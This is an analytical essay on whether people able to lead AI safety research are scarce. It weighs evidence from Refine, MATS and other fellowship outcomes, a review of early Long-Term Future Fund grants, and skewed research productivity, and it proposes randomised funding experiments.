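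A lead has to be good at several things at once. Adam Shimi ran Refine, a 2022 programme meant to produce researchers with their own agendas. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, he wrote that such people must want to work on the problem straight away, cope with the emotional and material difficulties of independent research, generate their own ideas, and be able to make mistakes and learn from them. Most of his participants did well on these four requirements, but each needed to improve on at least one. If one applicant in three meets each requirement, and the requirements are unrelated, only one in 81 meets all four. If supervising other people is a fifth requirement that one in three meets, the figure falls to one in 243.

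The only direct measurement of applicants' research taste comes from an exercise that MATS set in 2026. The 393 people who took it had all passed an earlier cut, and 55 of them (14%) got the top grade. The graders chose the threshold for that grade, so the 14% partly reflects how strict they were. MATS also caught 24 applicants misusing AI tools, and they scored as high on average as the top group. The exercise may therefore reward something that language models already do well, which is probably not what employers mean by taste.

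Kairos and Constellation think each additional researcher now helps the field less, especially those outside the top 10% of research talent. They based this on two years of running training programmes and on talks with about 30 senior leaders. They were also launching a programme for non-researchers, so they had a reason to play down the need for more research talent.

Successful fellowship projects don't refute any of this. Employers told MATS Research that three months is often too short to show who can work independently, so the work of some fellows who look like future leads probably reflects their mentor's research taste more than their own.

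However, taste can be rare among beginners without being rare among people who have had time to develop it. In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, the researcher LawrenceC (2023) remarked that newcomers' first research ideas are nearly always half-baked and improve with practice. If so, slow training explains the shortage better than a lack of people who could develop taste. A record of how people turned out would settle the question, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found only anecdotes about how hard leaders and founders are to find.

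### Grants from 2018 and 2019

The success rate of people given a chance to lead depends on how success is defined. Of 100 grantees, 80 might still be doing safety research two years later, 20 might have produced results that other researchers build on, and five might have agendas that employ other people. Only those five would be research leads, but a funder could honestly report a success rate of 80%, 20% or 5%.

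Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, made one of the few attempts to follow up a whole set of grants. He searched Google and two forums for each grantee in the Fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, and judged the results against what one might have expected. He mostly didn't contact the grantees, and he left out five grants because of conflicts of interest.

Of the other 23 grants, six went better than expected, five about as expected and three less well than hoped. Three failed, and Sempere found very little information about the remaining six. He called this a success rate of 30 to 40%, which roughly matches the share of the money that went to successful grants (41%). By number of grants, the rate is 48% if all six unknowns failed and 74% if they all succeeded. The unknowns were probably a mixture, because several of the grantees he followed up with who had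 no visible results had produced work but hadn't published it or had put it somewhere obscure.

These rates are respectable for speculative grants, but they are weak evidence about research leads. The successes included $39,000 for Robert Miles to make videos about AI alignment and $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow. Sempere kept nearly all of his individual assessments private to spare grantees whose projects had failed, so outsiders can't pick out the researchers and count how many went on to run a team. The Fund was also already rather different by 2021. A repeat of the evaluation now could cover more than seven years of careers, which is long enough to see who ended up employing others.

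Sempere also noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for did significantly better. He took this to suggest that people could start unpaid, show that they can do the work, and get funding later. This gives funders some reason to insist on a record. But people who can't afford to work unpaid never get a record, and we can't tell from Sempere's data how they would have done.

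### Refine's five participants

Refine aimed directly at the highest level of success. With money from the Long-Term Future Fund, Conjecture hosted it from August to October 2022 because Conjecture thought the field had far too few conceptual approaches to alignment. Shimi looked for resourceful people who thought in ways unusual for the field and hoped they would leave with radically different agendas.

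A few weeks after the programme ended, two of the five participants were pursuing their own research ideas, though not radically different ones. A third was still developing an idea, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before doing research. Shimi counted none of the five as a success and planned no second cohort.

Five people are too few to show that the ability is rare. If one participant in five could develop a radically new agenda, about a third of groups of five would still include nobody who could (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Even if the true rate were 45%, one group in 20 would include nobody. Shimi's test was also harder than leading research requires, since many good leads extend an established approach. He also applied it after three months. Two of the five had research directions of their own, which could just as easily count as a promising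 start.

Shimi mostly blamed the programme. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so the applicants were similar, with no chance of a linguist or a sociologist among them. He thought he should have selected more strictly for the four requirements. He also thought participants should have started with a tour of existing research and practice at finding holes in it, because without this the mentors spent much of their effort translating ideas into a form relevant to the problem. The participants said they would highly recommend the programme, and Shimi expected most or all of them to make relevant contributions.

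He also stopped because MATS was growing and he had come to believe that he would do more good working on alignment himself than training others to look for answers. Training stays slow when possible leads like him choose research over developing more leads.

### What became of fellowship alumni

More recent figures cover many more people. MATS, which counted 446 fellows over four years, reported that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded start-ups in the area. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* gave a preliminary figure, also around 80%, for more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships. About 11% of those alumni did another fellowship afterwards, so some of those still in the field were still in training.

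*Do application features predict post-program publications?* also reports that 146 of 199 fellows (73%) from MATS's fifth, sixth and seventh cohorts had at least one publication after the programme. The typical fellow had between one and three. Fellows in the oldest of these cohorts averaged more than 40 citations each, which suggests that other researchers use some of the work. But two or three people can account for most of such an average, and junior authors often publish work from a senior colleague's research agenda.

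Alumni of one cohort had a harder time at first. MATS followed up the fellows it had kept on for an extension in spring 2024. Within five months, 61% were working on AI safety full-time. A third of the group were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a PhD and 17% had no job. Only 6% worked at technical safety organisations, probably one person, since the percentages fit a group of 18. One fellow had co-founded an organisation. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone doing so. The third doing independent research may have had their own agendas, or may not have found jobs.

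The closest available count of research leads is the 10% of alumni who co-founded an organisation, but not every co-founder leads research well. Some may run the finances, sell a product, or pursue an agenda that no other researcher finds useful, and an organisation can stay active for years because one funder likes it. The figure also leaves out alumni who run teams at Google DeepMind or the AI Security Institute without having founded anything. So the share of alumni who are good research leads could be 3% or 15%.

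The figure also doesn't show how the people MATS rejected would have done with the same chance. Suppose 2,000 people apply, MATS takes 120, and 12 of those later found organisations. If MATS had taken the other 1,880 too, they might have founded organisations at the same rate, adding 188 founders, or at a twentieth of that rate, adding about nine. The 12 successes are equally compatible with both possibilities.

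It is also unclear how much of the alumni's success is due to the programme. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, checked what 17 programmes had published about their results. None had compared its participants with rejected applicants or any other group, and only two gave the response rate for the surveys behind their claims. At MATS, one of the two, 30% of surveyed alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspected that people this motivated would often have entered the field anyway.

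Founders differ on how much their work depended on MATS. In a reply to Thomas-Walters, Ryan Kidd of MATS quoted Marius Hobbhahn as saying that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland thought that something like Timaeus's agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. When MATS surveyed alumni in 2025 about how it had helped them, 32 mentioned better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a mentor's reference. If contacts and credentials matter about as much as skills, some rejected applicants may already have the ability and lack only the contacts and credentials to get employers' attention.

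AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme that puts newcomers into project teams, commissioned an outside assessment. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* traced 101 participants from three camps and found 21 who first published on AI after the camp, not counting work that came out of the camp itself. After setting aside those with earlier experience in related research, it concluded that the camp had plausibly changed the careers of eight. It put the cost of each new researcher at roughly $12,000 to $30,000, which is cheap, but it didn't assess the quality of anyone's research. Most of the successful participants it cites hold research posts at organisations that other people lead.

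### A few people produce most of the research

People who think research leads are scarce can also cite a 1926 study by Alfred Lotka, who counted publications by chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with *n* papers falls roughly as 1/*n*². For every 100 people with one paper, about 25 have two and one has ten. Among 1,000 authors who follow this rule and write at most 100 papers each, 612 write a single paper, and the 58 who write ten or more produce 45% of the papers.

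In 2012, Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis found the same kind of distribution much more widely, in 198 samples covering more than 600,000 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. A few people far outperformed the rest, by more than they would if performance followed a bell curve.

Differences in output can be much larger than differences in ability. If a good paper takes eight steps and the advantages multiply, someone who is 25% better than average at every step produces about six times as much (1.25⁸). Early success also brings money, colleagues and students, which help a researcher produce more papers. A few outstanding research leads may therefore be ahead of the others partly because they started first.

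How funders should respond to the skew depends on whether they can recognise the best people in advance. Suppose 100 people apply for grants of one unit each. If funded, the best applicant would produce research worth 100 units, the next four would produce 20 units each, the next 15 would produce four units each, and the other 80 would produce nothing. Funding everyone would cost 100 units and produce research worth 240, even though four in five grants would fail.

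Now suppose the funder makes only 20 grants, to the applicants who score highest in its selection process. The table shows how many productive programmes it would fund on average, and how many it would miss, at different levels of selection validity. It assumes that ability and scores both follow a bell curve.

| Selection validity | Value from the 20 funded | Value left among the other 80 |
|---|---|---|
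| 0 (a lottery) | 48 | 192 |
| 0.5 | 138 | 102 |
| 0.7 | 181 | 59 |
| 1 (perfect) | 240 | 0 |

Funding the other 80 would cost 80 units. If selection had a validity of 0.5, this would still be worthwhile, though most of these grants would fail. At 0.7 it would lose money, and the funder should stop before reaching the bottom of the ranking. Whether the bar should be high or low can therefore depend on a fairly modest difference in how well selection works, even when talent is equally scarce. Predictions from MATS applications reached validities between 0.3 and 0.6 for mentors' ratings, and predicting who will lead is presumably harder.

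LawrenceC published a senior researcher's check of their own judgement, which suggests that the best people are especially hard to spot. The researcher listed 60 junior people from past meetings, guessed how promising each had seemed at the time on a ten-point scale, and then rated them again based on what they had done since. The average rating barely changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37. Most ratings were between 5 and 8. If "most" means two thirds, the first impressions correlated at roughly 0.6 with the later ratings, which is good for a single meeting. However, the two people with the highest later ratings had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

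The researcher reconstructed the first impressions from memory, so knowing how people had turned out may have influenced them. The sample was also small, with sixty people and only one judge. But for research leads, the two misses matter more than the correlation, because in a field where a few people contribute most of the value, those two might contribute more than most of the others combined.

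Applications predict ordinary output to some extent. MATS built a statistical model that scored fellows using their applications. In comparisons between a fellow who later published and one who didn't, the model scored the first higher between 72% and 78% of the time. MATS tested the model on the same small cohorts it had used to build it, so the true figure is lower. For the two most recent of these cohorts, the best predictor was earlier publications, which don't help find people who have never had the chance to publish.

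### Why failures can be misleading

The early grants gave people little to work with. The ones Sempere assessed averaged about $35,000. Arb Research estimated that the Long-Term Future Fund paid about $80,000 a year to support a researcher, so the average grant would have funded about five months of work. Many independent researchers also work without colleagues or a supervisor and spend part of their grant period looking for the next grant.

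Suppose 30 people in a group of 100 could lead research. With a secure salary for two years, colleagues and an experienced adviser, 24 of the 30 succeed. With six months' funding and no colleagues or adviser, six do. A funder who offers all 100 people only the second arrangement will see a success rate of 6% and may conclude that hardly anyone can lead research, although 30 of them could.

Beth Barnes's career before METR shows that early results can mislead. She told LawrenceC that she had spent most of one research internship stuck on a bug she had introduced early on, and had concluded that technical research wasn't for her. An AI lab declined to extend her temporary post and offered her a very junior operations job instead. Staff at an AI lab also discussed firing her. When she later ran work trials, she found candidates hard to judge because their performance depended heavily on whether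 they worked from the office and how much attention she had given them. She mostly wanted to know how fast they would improve, which was even harder to assess.

Barnes is a single case, and we know about her because she succeeded. Her history shows that a future lead can fail repeatedly, but we can't infer from it how many people with similar failures could have become leads.

Working alone is only partly a fair test of whether someone can lead research. People who think supply is thin can argue that a lead works without direction by definition, and it is true that no adviser can supply a lead's judgement indefinitely. But a lead at Google DeepMind has a salary, colleagues and computing power, and never has to show that they can do without them. One of Shimi's four requirements was tolerating the hardships of independent work. An employer could remove that requirement, which would raise the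 share of applicants who qualify in the earlier example from one in 81 to one in 27.

Fellowships may overstate the number of potential leads, because a good mentor can make people look more able than they are. Short solo grants may understate it, because poor conditions make people look less able. Separating the effects of ability and support would require giving similar people different amounts of support and comparing the results, which neither Sempere's review nor Refine did.

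### People just below the bar

The best test of whether capable research leads are scarce is whether marginal grantees do much worse than average ones. Sempere's assessments could help with this test if the Fund still has its original ratings of the 23 grants, because someone could check whether the grants it was least sure of did worst. With only 23 grants, the check would detect only a large difference.

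The other evidence suggests that quality falls gradually around the bar, at least for people who contribute to research. Among the fellows MATS admitted, applications predicted mentors' ratings only moderately well, so the last people it admitted were probably not much worse than the first, and the next few it rejected were probably not much worse than the last it admitted. The senior researcher tended to think better of the lower-rated juniors over time, and the same or slightly worse of the higher-rated ones. Kairos and Constellation had the impression that returns were smaller outside the top 10%, which is evidence for a steeper fall, but they gave no figures. Nobody has published any comparison for leads.

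Thomas-Walters has proposed a cheap study using records programmes already have. It would use LinkedIn and publications to compare what applicants who only just got in and those who only just missed out were doing 18 months later. The comparison assumes that the two groups are nearly identical apart from the programme. Programmes would first need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their scores this way. Single cohorts are too small, so several programmes would have to pool their data.

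Pooling would matter even more for a study of how many people become leads. If 80% of participants and 60% of near-misses were working in the field, about 80 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 5% of participants and 2.5% of near-misses had become leads, the study would need about 900 people in each group for the same chance, and the follow-up would have to be longer than 18 months.

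The comparison would also mainly show how much the programmes help. If few near-misses became leads, they might have lacked ability, or they might have lacked the chance the programme gave others. Finding out whether they could lead requires funding them.

A funder could test how often people given the chance run productive programmes by making 200 grants of $100,000 a year for two years. Half would go to the applicants it would normally choose, and half to a random sample of the rest who pass a basic competence check. Within each half, a coin toss would decide who also gets an experienced adviser and a desk among other researchers. After four or five years, judges who don't know which group anyone belonged to would record who is still doing research, whose results others have used, and who has a research agenda that a team is employed to work on.

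If 20% of the usual choices became leads, a study with 100 people per group could detect a difference if only about 7% of the others did. It could easily miss a smaller difference. It could also miss much of the value of funding people below the bar if that value comes from one exceptional person in several hundred. The grants would cost $40 million, about 4% of what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI in 2026, and would pay for 400 person-years of research whatever the result. Advisers would be harder to find than the money, since a hundred grantees would need them.

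Kidd objected to selecting MATS participants at random because mentors are volunteers who will work only with people they choose. Kidd's other objection was that AI may match human abilities in a few years, and weaker cohorts would waste the best mentors' time before then. Alumni usually take another six to 18 months to found an organisation or reach a leading post, so the results of an experiment might come too late to use. These are good reasons not to experiment on MATS's mentors, but they don't apply to looking up what past applicants did next. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the findings.
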